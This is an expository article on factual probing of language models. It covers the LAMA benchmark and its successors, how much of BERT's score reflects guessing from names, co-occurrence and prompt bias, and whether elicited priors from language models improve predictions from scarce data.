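# Language models as stores of real-world knowledge, and what factual probing shows about using them for prediction

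## Stored facts, educated guesses and priors

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the words of a text, given other words in the same text. Developers train it by having it predict words in a very large collection of writing, such as encyclopedia articles, books and news, and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. They call the result pretrained because this happens before anyone puts the model to a particular use. Although nobody enters facts into it, a pretrained model will often continue "Dante was born in" with "Florence", and since 2019 researchers have studied how many such facts a model holds. Others have used models as a source of background knowledge for prediction, for example to judge which features of a house should matter for its price when they have data on only a few sales.

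Word prediction can teach a model facts because grammar alone is not enough to predict words well. Grammar narrows what can follow "Dante was born in" to a place or a date, but to give the right place a high probability, the model's weights have to encode some information about Dante. *Language Models* (2023), a guide for non-specialists, makes the general point that a sufficiently powerful model can implicitly learn a variety of world knowledge this way.

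### Asking a model for a fact

Most of the early studies used BERT, a masked model that Google released in 2018. BERT is trained to predict randomly hidden words from the text on both sides, as Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky (2020) explain in *A Primer in BERTology*, a survey of over 150 studies. Next-word models, such as the GPT series and the chatbots built on such models, use only the words that come before. In the sentence "Dante was born in ___ in the year 1265", BERT can use the year to fill the blank, but a next-word model has to predict the missing word from "Dante was born in" alone.

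Both kinds of model represent each word, or piece of a word, as a long vector of numbers, called a hidden state, which they revise layer by layer according to the context. Unlike the weights, which stay fixed after training, hidden states depend on the text, so "Florence" gets different ones in a sentence about Dante and in a sentence about Florence Nightingale. To fill a blank, the model converts a hidden state (at the blank itself for BERT, at the word just before it for a next-word model) into a probability for every word in its vocabulary. Researchers can also train a simple linear model, called a linear probe, to estimate a quantity such as a city's population directly from the hidden states.

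Knowledge bases, which are databases of facts, often store each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, born in, Florence). A user asks for (Dante, born in, X) and the database returns X. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) put the same query to language models in words. They wrote one template for each relation, such as "[S] was born in [O]", then filled in the subject and left the object blank to make a cloze statement, "Dante was born in ___". They defined a model as knowing the fact if it fills the blank correctly. Tests of this kind are called factual probes, and their collection, LAMA, became the best known.

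For each cloze statement, the model ranks the candidate words by probability. Precision at one, or P@1, is 1 if the correct word comes first and 0 otherwise, so its average over many facts is the share the model gets right. P@10 is 1 if the correct word is anywhere in the top ten. For the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, born in Florence, the larger version of BERT ranked Rome first and Florence second, with scores equal to one decimal place, followed by Naples, Milan and Bologna. This result scores 0 on P@1 and 1 on P@10. All five guesses are Italian cities, which suggests that the model used something other than a stored birthplace.

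A wrong answer does not prove that the fact is missing, since another wording might have brought it out, so Petroni and colleagues treat their scores as a lower bound. Wording is also a problem with today's chatbots, whose later training rewards answering questions over continuing documents. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) therefore ask for each fact in two ways, by having the model complete a passage and by asking a direct question after the same passage. They count as factual knowledge only what a model can answer without external tools. This is parametric knowledge, which comes from the weights alone, without web search or supplied documents.

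### Three ways of being right

When a model fills in the blank correctly, it may have recalled a stored fact. This is likely for Dante, because there is a great deal of text about him. But *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "Astrid Lindgren was born in", which a model completes with "Sweden". The model may have stored the children's author's birthplace, or it may have learned only that people with Swedish-sounding names tend to come from Sweden. P@1 counts the answer as correct in both cases.

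Guessing from a regularity is easiest to see when the regularity fails. Rogers and colleagues report that BERT predicts that a person with an Italian-sounding name is Italian even when this is wrong. The name may not even be necessary. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) hid both the subject and the object from BERT, leaving only a phrase such as "was born in" between two blanks. For many relations, the distribution of its answers still resembled the one it gave with the subjects in place.

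To separate recall from guessing, Saynova and colleagues asked for each fact in several paraphrases, reasoning that an answer that changes with the wording is only a guess. They also used a name generator to invent people. A model cannot have memorised anything about a person who does not exist, so a consistent answer about one must come from a cue such as the form of the name. They then re-examined 1,209 statements that GPT-2 XL, a next-word model from 2019, completes correctly and that earlier work had treated as recall. They judged 510 of them likely to rest on surface cues, and found that 365 concerned subjects too obscure for memorisation to be likely.

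A model can also be right about something no training text contained. Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, took respondents from a long-running American household survey and described each to a model in a few sentences. One sample description is of a 37-year-old man in Tennessee who works in architecture and engineering, has 14 years of education, and is married with one child. To predict whether he owns or rents his home, the model can use only what it has absorbed about people like him. To prevent the models from recalling answers, the economists favoured those with a documented training cutoff, the date after which a model has seen no training text, and tested them on data from after that date.

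A model may draw on the same sort of knowledge to guess Lindgren's birthplace and to guess whether the man in Tennessee owns his home, but the two questions test it differently. Lindgren's birthplace is in print in many places, so a correct answer doesn't show whether the model remembered it or guessed. The value of a regularity also depends on what the model is for. Relying on regularities is a defect in a reference work, which shouldn't place every Argentine with an Italian name in Italy, but it is nearly the whole point for someone who wants to predict the circumstances of strangers.

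### Scoring a prediction

Wages and house prices are numbers, so predictions of them can be scored by how far off they are. The usual score is the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared miss. If three house-price predictions miss by 1, 1 and 4 thousand dollars, the squares are 1, 1 and 16, their average is 6, and the RMSE is about 2.4 thousand dollars. This is higher than the average miss of 2 thousand dollars because squaring gives the large miss more weight.

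An RMSE means little without a baseline to compare it with. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines a baseline as a reference model that helps developers quantify the minimum a new model must achieve to be useful. When the outcome is a number, the simplest baseline predicts the average for everybody. For cloze statements, Petroni and colleagues used a baseline that ignores the subject and ranks answers by how often they occur for the relation. If a language model can't beat that baseline, its score is no evidence that it uses the subject, such as Dante, to choose an answer.

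### Priors, and what data do to them

In statistics, the standard way to express background knowledge before turning to the data is a prior, which is a probability distribution for the unknown quantity. Its mean is the best guess, and its variance expresses how uncertain that guess is. Combining the prior with the data gives a new distribution, the posterior.

Suppose an agronomist expects a new fertiliser to raise a field's yield by 0.5 tonnes per hectare, with a variance of 0.04 (a standard deviation of 0.2). Ten test plots then show an average gain of 0.1, and the variance of a single plot is 1. If both the prior and the plot results follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the posterior mean is a weighted average of the two figures. Each figure is weighted by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance (*Posterior mean*, 2026). For several observations, the precision of the data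 is the number of observations divided by the variance of one (Anderson, 2019, University of Illinois lecture notes).

Posterior mean = (prior precision × prior mean + data precision × data mean) / (prior precision + data precision)

The prior's precision is 1/0.04 = 25, and the precision of the ten plots is 10/1 = 10. So the prior gets a weight of 25/35, about 71%, and the estimate is (25 × 0.5 + 10 × 0.1)/35 = 13.5/35, or about 0.39. The agronomist's opinion counts for as much as 25 plots. If the trial grew to 100 plots with the same average, the estimate would fall to 0.18, and with 1,000 plots to 0.11. The stated variance matters as much as the best guess. If the agronomist had said 0.5 with a variance of 1, the prior would have counted for one plot, and the estimate after ten plots would have been 0.14.

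Whether 0.39 is a better estimate than the 0.1 from the plots alone depends on the true gain, which nobody observes. The table gives each method's RMSE over many imagined repetitions of the ten-plot trial, for four possible values of the true gain.

| True gain | Ten plots alone | Prior (0.5, variance 0.04) plus ten plots |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
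| −0.5 | 0.32 | 0.72 |

A correct prior cuts the error by more than two thirds. Even a prior that is off by 0.4, twice its own standard deviation, gives a slightly smaller error than no prior, because averages of ten plots vary a lot and the prior reduces that variation. The advantage disappears once the prior is off by more than about 0.42. This follows from the rule Zou and Liu (2026) state in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* that a prior improves on having none only if the variance it removes exceeds the square of the bias it adds. The last row shows the most dangerous case, in which the fertiliser does harm and the ten plots average −0.5, but the combined estimate is still +0.21, so the farmer buys it.

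Variable names can have a similar effect when language models make numerical predictions from examples in a prompt. In *Variable names provide priors*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) built tasks on physical formulas, such as the one for the bending of a beam, where the depth of the cross-section matters far more than the width. They then gave models examples in which the two variables' roles were swapped, and scored the predictions from +1 (following the real roles) to −1 (following the swapped ones). With five contradicting examples, the median score across such tasks was −0.86 with neutral labels but only −0.24 with the real names, so the models followed the examples less closely when they saw the real names. The size of this effect varied widely between models. On a scale where 0 means that the names have no effect and 1 that the examples have none, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.04 and Gemini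 3 Flash 0.81.

### From stored facts to better predictions

In *LMPriors*, Choi, Cundy and colleagues (2022) propose using a language model in place of a human expert to judge which variables are plausible predictors. For example, an algorithm that predicts commuting times from a small table may find that favourite colour is a useful predictor, which a person would dismiss at once because they know what a commute is. The researchers argue that a language model can supply this judgement because it could not predict words across so many kinds of text without rich knowledge of the concepts in them. In *Give Me the Facts!*, a survey of factual probing, Youssef, Koraş and colleagues (2023) make the related claim that the facts a model has stored explain its performance on downstream tasks, which are the tasks people later use it for.

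The case for using language models in prediction starts from their ability to complete factual statements correctly, which is taken to show that they store facts about the world. If so, they should also give sensible estimates of quantities that nobody has measured yet. Prompting a model for these estimates and their uncertainty produces an elicited prior, which ought to improve predictions from scarce data.

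Petroni and colleagues warned that BERT's good scores at completing factual statements may not reflect understanding, since the model could have learned only which objects tend to occur near which subjects.

Even when a fact is stored in a model's weights, the model may not be able to use it for another task. Rogers and colleagues describe a study in which BERT could fill in that people walk into houses and that houses are big, but could not infer that a house is bigger than a person. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports that different parameters support the same fact under different tasks. If so, completing a cloze statement correctly is weak evidence of success on other tasks. Similarly, finding a quantity in the hidden states with a linear probe does not show that the model uses it.

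A text can state outright that Florence is Dante's birthplace, but often no text states how much one variable affects another in a given population and in given units. When Ma and colleagues gave five models only the names of the variables in 20 scientific datasets, with no examples, the median R² was −0.335. Always predicting the average scores 0, so the models did worse than the simplest baseline. With five examples, the same models did better than the three strongest conventional methods in the comparison. This fits the paper's interpretation that a model's knowledge covers the direction and rough shape of a relation better than its size.

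A prior also needs a variance, and a model that fills in a blank correctly may still be unable to judge how wrong it might be. Zou and Liu found that the uncertainty models state for their own guesses is unreliable. In the fertiliser example, the variance alone moved the estimate from 0.39 to 0.14.

Another problem is contamination, which occurs when the test data or its answers appear in the training text. Zou and Liu note that hundreds of tutorials discuss the standard datasets of statistics, including which variables raise or lower the outcome. A model that produces an excellent prior for one of those datasets may be reproducing what it learned from the tutorials, and its prior for a farmer's new trial could be much worse.

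## The LAMA benchmark

In 2019 the usual way to turn text into a knowledge base was a chain of programs. One found the names in a sentence, another linked a later mention such as "the poet" to Dante, another matched Dante to a database entry, and a relation extractor identified the relation the sentence expressed. Several of these programs needed training examples labelled by people, and a mistake in one carried over to the next. Petroni and colleagues at Facebook and University College London wanted to know whether a pretrained language model could replace the chain. Users would ask it for facts in ordinary words, and nobody would have to decide in advance which relations to store. They built LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis) to measure how close existing models came to this.

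### The questions

LAMA's facts come from four collections. The largest, T-REx, has 34,039 facts from the public knowledge base Wikidata. They cover 41 relations, such as official language, record label and continent, with at most 1,000 facts for each. Google-RE adds 5,527 places of birth, dates of birth and places of death that people extracted from Wikipedia by hand. ConceptNet, a database of common sense, supplies 11,458 facts, for example that ravens can fly. The last 305 come from SQuAD, a question-answering dataset. The researchers rewrote its questions as statements, so "Who developed the theory of relativity?" became "The theory of relativity was developed by ___".

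Only T-REx and Google-RE needed the hand-written templates. ConceptNet's contributors had already written sentences containing both the subject and the object, so making the test items only required hiding the object.

Every answer must be a single token. Tokens are the whole words or pieces of words that a model reads and writes. Producing an answer of several tokens involves extra settings, such as how strongly to penalise long answers, and Petroni and colleagues worried that these would make it harder to measure the model's stored knowledge. The rule excludes many facts. Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024) point out in *BEAR*, a later benchmark, that the case-sensitive version of BERT splits "Togo" into two tokens, and that a one-token rule would exclude 32% of the world's country names for that model.

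Models also differ in vocabulary size, from about 30,000 tokens for BERT to about 800,000 for ELMo, another early model. A larger vocabulary contains more tokens that could outrank the right answer. LAMA therefore limits every model's ranking to the roughly 21,000 tokens that all the tested models share.

Some questions have several right answers. Kenya maintains diplomatic relations with many countries, but each LAMA question tests for only one, here Uganda. Before ranking, the researchers removed any other answers that their data listed as correct. Wiland and colleagues still consider testing for a single answer a flaw, because a model can give a true answer and get no credit. Removing the other listed answers partly addresses this, but it doesn't help when the data omit a correct answer, as the ConceptNet questions show. BERT-large, the larger of the two BERT models, ranked "wings" first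 for "Birds have ___", where the expected answer was "feathers", and "short" first for "Time is ___", where the expected answer was "finite".

### What the models scored

Petroni and colleagues tested six models without further training. They reported P@1 for each relation and averaged these scores, so a relation with 50 facts counts as much as one with 1,000. On T-REx, BERT-large reached 32.3% and BERT-base 31.1%.

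The other four models scored between 4.7% and 18.3%, less than the 22.0% a program would get by always guessing the most common answers for each relation. Two of them were next-word models, which are at a disadvantage on LAMA whenever a template continues after the blank, as in "Paul Toungui is a ___ by profession". The six models were also trained on very different amounts of text, and the researchers say they were not comparing designs.

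The baseline's 22.0% is high because some answers are much more common than others in T-REx. Wiland and colleagues found that "Antarctica" is the answer to 72% of its questions about continents, since a random sample of Wikidata entries contains many small polar islands. The baseline also has an advantage because it takes its frequencies from the test answers, which BERT never saw in that form. The table gives P@1 in per cent for each type of relation. The two columns for the relation extractor differ in how much help it had.

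| Type of relation | Relations | Facts | Commonest answers | Extractor, exact name matching | Extractor with oracle | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one (a capital and its country) | 2 | 937 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 10.0 | 74.5 |
| Many-to-one (many places, one continent) | 23 | 20,006 | 23.9 | 5.4 | 33.8 | 34.2 |
| Many-to-many (countries that share borders) | 16 | 13,096 | 22.0 | 7.7 | 36.7 | 24.3 |
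| All of T-REx | 41 | 34,039 | 22.0 | 6.1 | 33.8 | 32.3 |

The one-to-one relations are the best evidence in the study that BERT uses the subject of the question. Their answers hardly ever repeat, so a baseline that always guesses the most common answer gets almost nothing right, while BERT-large is right three times out of four. But only two of the 41 relations are one-to-one, and both concern capitals, which are among the facts that an encyclopedia repeats most often. Without those two relations, BERT-large would average 30.1% and the baseline 23.1%. On many-to-many relations, BERT-large is only about two points ahead of the baseline, even though the baseline ignores the subject.

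The results on Google-RE vary just as much. BERT-large named the right birthplace for 16.1% of people, compared with 4.6% for guessing the most common answer. For dates of birth it scored 1.4%, below the 1.9% for guessing the most common answer, even though its training text very probably included the Wikipedia sentences that state those dates. *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions* (Petroni, Lewis and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, reports that when each question came with a relevant Wikipedia passage, BERT-large's score rose to 98.1% on dates of birth and from 32.3% to 62.6% on T-REx. This suggests that BERT could find a date of birth in a passage but had not memorized it in training. Date of birth is also the only relation in LAMA whose answer is a number, so the benchmark gives little support for asking models for quantities.

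On the SQuAD statements, BERT-large scored 17.4%. DrQA, a system that searches Wikipedia and takes the answer from the articles, scored 37.5%. The gap is smaller when a correct answer anywhere in the top ten counts, with BERT-large at 57.1% and DrQA at 63.5%.

### The comparison with extracted knowledge bases

Petroni and colleagues made their strongest claim about the relation extractor, a 2017 neural model trained on Wikipedia sentences labelled with Wikidata relations. They gave it the sentences that state the test facts and had it build a small knowledge base from them. To answer a question, a program looked up the subject there and ranked the objects by the extractor's confidence.

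The difficult step was matching names to entries. When the program matched them only by exact spelling, the knowledge base answered 6.1% of the T-REx questions. The researchers then added an oracle, which used the correct answers. If the extractor found any relation of the right type in a sentence, the oracle linked it to the right subject and object, even if the extractor had picked the wrong ones. This raised the score to 33.8%, just above BERT-large. On Google-RE, the oracle version scored 7.6% and BERT-large 10.5%. To test whether BERT's advantage came only from having trained on more text, the researchers also gave the extractor another 100 million words, and saw no significant change.

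Petroni et al. (2019) concluded that language models trained on ever more text might become a viable alternative to knowledge bases extracted from text. The result supports that narrow claim, since the extractor had help that no real system could get and BERT had none. It doesn't show that BERT could replace a knowledge base that people maintain. The T-REx facts come from Wikidata, so a user could find all of them there, while BERT's first answer was wrong about two times in three.

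### Is the score a lower bound?

A model's P@1 can depend on very small differences in probability. The composer Conti was born in Florence, but BERT-large ranked Rome first, with both cities at about 0.17, followed by Naples at 0.15, Milan at 0.09 and Bologna at 0.08 (converted from the log probabilities in the paper). For the place of death of another composer, Adolphe Adam, it gave Paris 0.61 and the runner-up, London, 0.03. LAMA scores Conti as 0 and Adam as 1. A slightly different wording could easily put Florence ahead of Rome, whereas Adam's answer looks secure.

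This is why Petroni and colleagues treat the score as a lower bound. They found that a different template would have worked better for some relations and worse for others. They defend using a single template by comparing it to querying an ordinary knowledge base, which also accepts only one form of a query. If a database stores a relation as "works-For" and a user asks for "is-working-for", it returns nothing, even though it contains the fact.

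Later work confirmed that the wording of a prompt greatly affects accuracy. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, raised accuracy on LAMA from 31.1% to 39.6% by searching for better prompts. But LAMA's own templates were much better than typical ones. Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?*, prepared 100 templates for each of the 41 relations. On a harder selection of the T-REx facts, BERT-large scored 24.5% with LAMA's templates and 11% on average with the new ones.

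The lower-bound argument holds only if every correct answer reflects a stored fact, but a program that has no information about any subject gets 22% on T-REx. Poorly worded prompts lower the score relative to the number of facts the model holds, and lucky guesses raise it. The LAMA score alone isn't enough to determine which effect is larger.

Petroni and colleagues also thought that an answer might be useful without being ranked first. BERT had the correct object among its top ten for around 60% of the T-REx questions, and among its top 100 for 80%. They remark that a downstream model, which takes BERT's output as its input, could learn to use such an answer if it ranked high enough. People who now want to use language models for prediction reason in a similar way, but the paper doesn't test the idea. The 60% also looks less impressive because the paper found that BERT-large generally answers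 with the right type of thing even when the answer is wrong. There are only seven continents, so a model that has merely learned to reply with a continent will nearly always have the right one in its top ten.

A downstream model would also benefit from a measure of how reliable each of BERT's answers is. The original study found that the more probability BERT-large gave to its first answer, the more often that answer was right. But the probabilities were much too high. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) tested models on 7,731 factual questions with fixed answer choices and compared each model's confidence with its accuracy. For BERT-large, the two differed by 45 percentage points on average. Combining its answers to five paraphrases of each question reduced the gap to 20 points, which is still too large to treat its confidence as the probability that an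 answer is correct.

### The warning about co-occurrence

Petroni and colleagues report that BERT beat the extractor on Google-RE, but they warn that it may have learned only which objects occur near which subjects. BERT-large did better on facts whose object occurs often in its training text, but they found no such link for the subject. This fits their warning, since one would expect more text about a person to help if BERT-large were mainly storing facts about people and places.

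Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, tested how well co-occurrence counts alone can answer factual questions. They used the T-REx part of LAMA and models from the GPT-Neo family, whose training text is public. For each possible answer to a question, a simple program counted the training documents that mention both that answer and the subject, then chose the answer with the highest count. When the possible answers were limited to those that occur for the relation in question, the program got about 60% right, as many as GPT-J, the largest model they tested in full, with six billion parameters. The program uses the relation only to narrow down the candidates, so it gives the same answer for "was born in" and "died in" if the same cities are possible answers to both.

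Matching a model's score with co-occurrence counts does not prove that the model relies on them, and Dante and Florence co-occur partly because he was born there. GPT-J's mistakes are better evidence that it does. It answered that Google owns Bell Labs, which occurs with Google in 5,167 documents and with its actual owner, Nokia, in 1,744. In 38% of its wrong answers, GPT-J preferred a word that occurs with the subject more often than the correct one does. Larger models, up to GPT-4, scored higher overall but were also less accurate when the subject and the correct answer co-occur less often.

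Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) tried to establish cause and effect in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*. They measured how much more likely BERT was to choose the object that shares the most sentences with a subject in its training text than the next most frequent one. Some of their templates deliberately expressed the wrong relation, such as "was constructed outside of" in place of "is located in", so a model that used the relation should have changed its answer. For BERT-large, an object's chance of being chosen rose by about 20 percentage points if it was the most frequent one. Having seen the exact sentence in training raised the chance of the correct answer by only 4 points. These estimates are reliable only if the study accounted for everything that affects both the counts and the answers, which nobody can check. They also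 come partly from the wrong-relation templates, so they don't translate into a share of the LAMA score. Still, they support the original warning, at least for BERT.

### Why an old test still matters

The models in the LAMA study are now of historical interest. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, scored 19.9% on the 7,731 questions of Wiland and colleagues' benchmark, while the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, released in 2023, scored 66.9%. Today's frontier models store nearly all the facts covered by recent tests. The study's method of turning facts from a database into cloze statements is still used.

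The method takes little compute because it requires no training, and Kissling and colleagues add that it keeps fluency and style from affecting the result, as they can when a model answers freely. Youssef and colleagues counted 44 datasets for factual probing by 2023. Some correct flaws in LAMA, such as LAMA-UHN, which drops questions whose subject's name gives the answer away, and WIKI-UNI, which makes all answers equally common. Others apply LAMA's design to medicine and law. mLAMA translates LAMA into 53 languages, and according to *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks* (2025), researchers still use mLAMA to evaluate multilingual models.

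Wiland and colleagues kept some of LAMA's templates but changed how the model answers. For "The capital of Uganda is ___", they fill in each of several possible capitals and check which complete sentence the model assigns the highest probability. This allows answers of any length, and the same test works for both masked and next-word models.

Like LAMA, the 2026 benchmark WikiProfile (Calderon et al.) asks models to complete statements, but it starts from Wikipedia sentences instead of triples. It also distinguishes facts a model has encoded from facts it knows. A fact counts as encoded if the model can produce it in at least one of two settings that resemble its training text. This follows the lower-bound argument that a model that fails with one wording might succeed with another. A fact counts as known only if the model correctly answers all four questions about it, which differ in wording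 and direction.

LAMA is still in use, sometimes for purposes its makers did not plan. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) trained models on text with most names replaced by placeholders, to make them rely on supplied documents instead of memory. Without documents, the models answered factual questions at close to chance level, partly because the questions had placeholders for names too. When given a passage with each LAMA question, one of these models scored 48.5%, and its counterpart trained on ordinary text scored 43.2%.

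*LLMpedia* (2026) argues that LAMA and tests like it measure only what the experimenter thought to ask. Better templates cannot fix this. The T-REx part covers 41 relations between named things, none of which has a numerical answer, so a model could score perfectly on all 41 and still estimate wages or house prices poorly.

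## Tests of how much of the LAMA score was guessing

On the T-REx questions, BERT-large beat a baseline that ignores the subject by only ten points. That lead may come from stored facts or from better guessing, for example from the form of a name. In the two years after LAMA appeared, several groups tried to tell the two apart. They removed questions whose answers BERT could guess from a name, rebuilt the test so that no answer was more common than another, and checked whether methods that raise the score find more facts in the model. Most of these experiments used BERT-base, which has 110 million parameters, or BERT-large. The scores are P@1 averaged over relations.

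### Names that give the answer away

In *E-BERT*, Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) asked BERT-base for the native languages of French-speaking actors. It correctly answered French for Jean Marais but Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name, which makes the first answer look like a guess from "Jean". For three others it chose Albanian (Orane Demazis), Spanish (Sylvia Lopez) and English (Annick Alane).

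To measure how much BERT gained from names that hint at the answer, the researchers deleted the questions containing them and called the rest LAMA-UHN, for "unhelpful names". They used two filters, one of which, the string match filter, deletes a question if the answer is part of the subject's name, as in "Fiat Multipla is produced by ___". It removed 12% of all questions, but 81% of those about manufacturers and 75% of those about what something is named after.

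The person name filter detects subtler clues in people's names. To check the question about Jean Marais's native language, the researchers had BERT complete "Jean is a common name in the following language: ___" and the same sentence with "Marais". They deleted the question if French, the correct answer, was among BERT's top three answers for either name. They applied the filter to seven relations about people's languages, nationalities, and places of birth and death, replacing "language" with "city" or "country" as needed. It removed 58% of the questions about native language and 56% of those about nationality.

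Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, report that BERT-base scores 31.1% on the full T-REx set and 21.8% on the part that remains after both filters. Always giving the most common answer scores 23.8% on that part, slightly better than BERT-base. This baseline ignores the subject but takes its frequencies from the test answers.

Poerner and colleagues' own averages also include the Google-RE questions. On these averages, BERT-base fell from 29.2% to 22.3% after the string match filter and to 20.2% after both filters. So about three quarters of the drop came from questions that contained their own answer.

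The surviving questions may be harder because they concern more obscure people and things. A modified BERT in the same paper helps to test this. The researchers took vectors that another program had learned from the text of Wikipedia pages and the links between them, and converted these into the form that BERT uses for words. In place of the words "Jean Marais", for example, they gave BERT the vector for the actor's page, so that it had no spelling to guess from. The table compares the two versions, with P@1 in per cent.

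| Relation | Questions before and after filtering | BERT-base with names | BERT-base with page vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | 982 → 191 | 85.6 → 31.4 | 41.6 → 42.9 |
| Named after | 645 → 160 | 61.6 → 5.0 | 8.8 → 10.0 |
| Native language | 977 → 415 | 72.2 → 45.8 | 85.8 → 81.9 |
| Place of birth | 944 → 728 | 21.1 → 9.8 | 26.4 → 20.3 |
| Capital of | 234 → 218 | 73.9 → 74.8 | 41.5 → 42.2 |
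| All T-REx and Google-RE relations | | 29.2 → 20.2 | 29.1 → 28.2 |

The version without names lost less than one point overall, so the questions left after filtering are not much harder in themselves. The exception is birthplace questions, on which both versions lost more than six points. The "capital of" results support BERT, since hardly any of those questions contained their answer and the ordinary model scored as well after filtering as before.

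LAMA-UHN's filters delete questions that BERT could have guessed, whether or not it had also stored the answer, so the benchmark does not measure how many facts BERT has stored. Poerner and colleagues argue only that a correct answer about someone with a typical French name is not enough evidence that BERT has stored facts about that person.

BERT's answers also depend on which name is used for the subject. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Can Prompt Probe Pretrained Language Models?*, collected up to five names for each subject from Wikidata and asked the same question with each. BERT-large gave Washington as the capital of "the U.S." but Chicago as the capital of "America", and Beijing as the capital of "China" but Bangkok as that of "Cathay". In each of the four models they tested, fewer than 40% of the answers on average stayed the same when the name changed. A database would return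 the same stored fact under any of a country's listed names.

### Evenly spread answers

LAMA-UHN does not prevent another kind of guessing. A model that answers "Antarctica" whenever it is given an island and asked which continent it is on will be right about most of LAMA's islands. In 2021 Cao and colleagues therefore built WIKI-UNI, a set of Wikidata facts about as large as the T-REx part of LAMA and covering the same 41 relations. Within each relation, every answer occurs equally often. If a relation has 100 possible cities and ten people for each, a program that always names the same city is right 1% of the time.

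In the researchers' run, BERT-large scored 30.4% on LAMA and 16.5% on WIKI-UNI with the same prompts. In LAMA, the five most common answers to a relation account for 48% of its questions on average, and BERT's five most common predictions account for 58%. In WIKI-UNI, the five most common answers account for 8% of the questions, but BERT's five most common predictions account for 52%. BERT kept predicting the same few cities and countries although the correct answers were much more varied. For more than half of the relations, the correlation between how often BERT predicted each answer on LAMA and how often it did on WIKI-UNI was above 0.8.

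To find where these favourites came from, Cao and colleagues ran their test with both the subject and the object hidden. They call BERT's answers in this test the prompt-only distribution. For more than half of the relations, its correlation with BERT's ordinary predictions on WIKI-UNI was above 0.6. WIKI-UNI's answers are evenly spread, so a model that knew every fact would spread its predictions evenly there. On LAMA, even such a model would predict the common answers often, so the comparison would be less informative. The researchers conclude that BERT makes guided guesses, drawing on a distribution set mainly by the prompt and adjusting it moderately for the subject. Later work calls the prompt's influence prompt bias.

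Elazar and colleagues found the same influence with a different method, causal analysis. BERT-base was about 12 percentage points more likely to choose an object, and BERT-large about 9, if that object was the one that occurred most often with the prompt's wording in the training text.

Prompt bias can also hide facts that a model has stored. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!*, found that with the subject hidden, BERT-base gives "Christian" a probability of about 90% in LAMA's prompt about religion. When they asked about Albanians, it answered "Christian" too. They then took the hidden state at the blank with the subject in place and subtracted the one with the subject hidden, and BERT answered "Muslim". The same subtraction changed its answer for the ice hockey player Tuukka Rask from "forward" to "goaltender", and for the developer of iChat from Intel to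 Apple. In these cases the model held information about the subject, but the prompt's bias outweighed it.

BERT-large's accuracy fell to 16.5% on WIKI-UNI, but the accuracy of always giving the most common answer fell much further, from 22.0% on LAMA to 1.7%. BERT-large was therefore about 8 points ahead of this baseline on LAMA and about 15 points ahead on WIKI-UNI, where it was right about ten times as often. Because the answers in WIKI-UNI are evenly spread, a guess that ignores the subject is rarely right, which makes BERT's use of the subject easier to see.

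Guessing may not account for all of the fall. Jiang and colleagues had already corrected for common answers in another way, by computing BERT's accuracy separately for each distinct answer in LAMA and then averaging, so that French counts once however many people in the data speak it. By this measure, the baseline scored 2.2%, BERT-base 22.8% and BERT-large 25.7%. Giving every answer equal weight thus lowered BERT-large's score by about 7 points on LAMA's own facts, while moving to WIKI-UNI lowered it by 14. Part of the difference may come from facts with rarer answers, on which BERT-large is known to be less accurate.

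### Searching for better prompts

Some researchers tried to remove guesses from the LAMA score, and others tried to raise it with better prompts. If the score is a lower bound, as Petroni and colleagues argued, a better prompt should reveal facts that the original template missed. The three best-known methods learn their prompts from up to about 1,000 Wikidata facts per relation, none of which appear in LAMA.

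LPAQA, a method from Jiang and colleagues, looks for natural wordings. It finds Wikipedia sentences that mention both the subject and the object of a known fact and turns the words between them into a template. It also paraphrases existing templates by translating them into German and back. For each relation, it then keeps the one template that gets the most training facts right. This raised BERT-base's score from 31.1% to 34.1% and BERT-large's from 32.3% to 39.4%.

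Some of the gains came from fixing poor templates. LAMA's template for nationality is "[X] is ___ citizen", and its listed answer for a Norwegian is "Norway", although the grammatical answer is "Norwegian". BERT-base got none of these questions right, and for the Norwegian Jens Evensen it predicted "Danish". Replacing "is affiliated with the ___ religion" with "who converted to ___" raised accuracy on religion by 60 points, to about 60%. However, 54% of LAMA's religion questions have the same answer, so the new template was only about 6 points better than always giving that answer.

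Small changes in a prompt's wording can change the score greatly, even without any training. Cao and colleagues (2022) wrote at least five prompts with the same meaning for each of 32 relations. BERT-large scored 23.5% with the worst prompt for each relation and 46.7% with the best. For the relation about which languages people speak, its accuracy ranged from 3.9% to 65.4% depending on the prompt.

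*AutoPrompt* (2020) does not require prompts to be readable. Its program starts with a row of blanks after the subject and repeatedly replaces one of them with the word it estimates will most increase the probability of the correct answers to the training facts. For nationality, it produced "[X] m³ badminton pieces internationally representing ___". Such prompts raised BERT-base's score to 42.2%.

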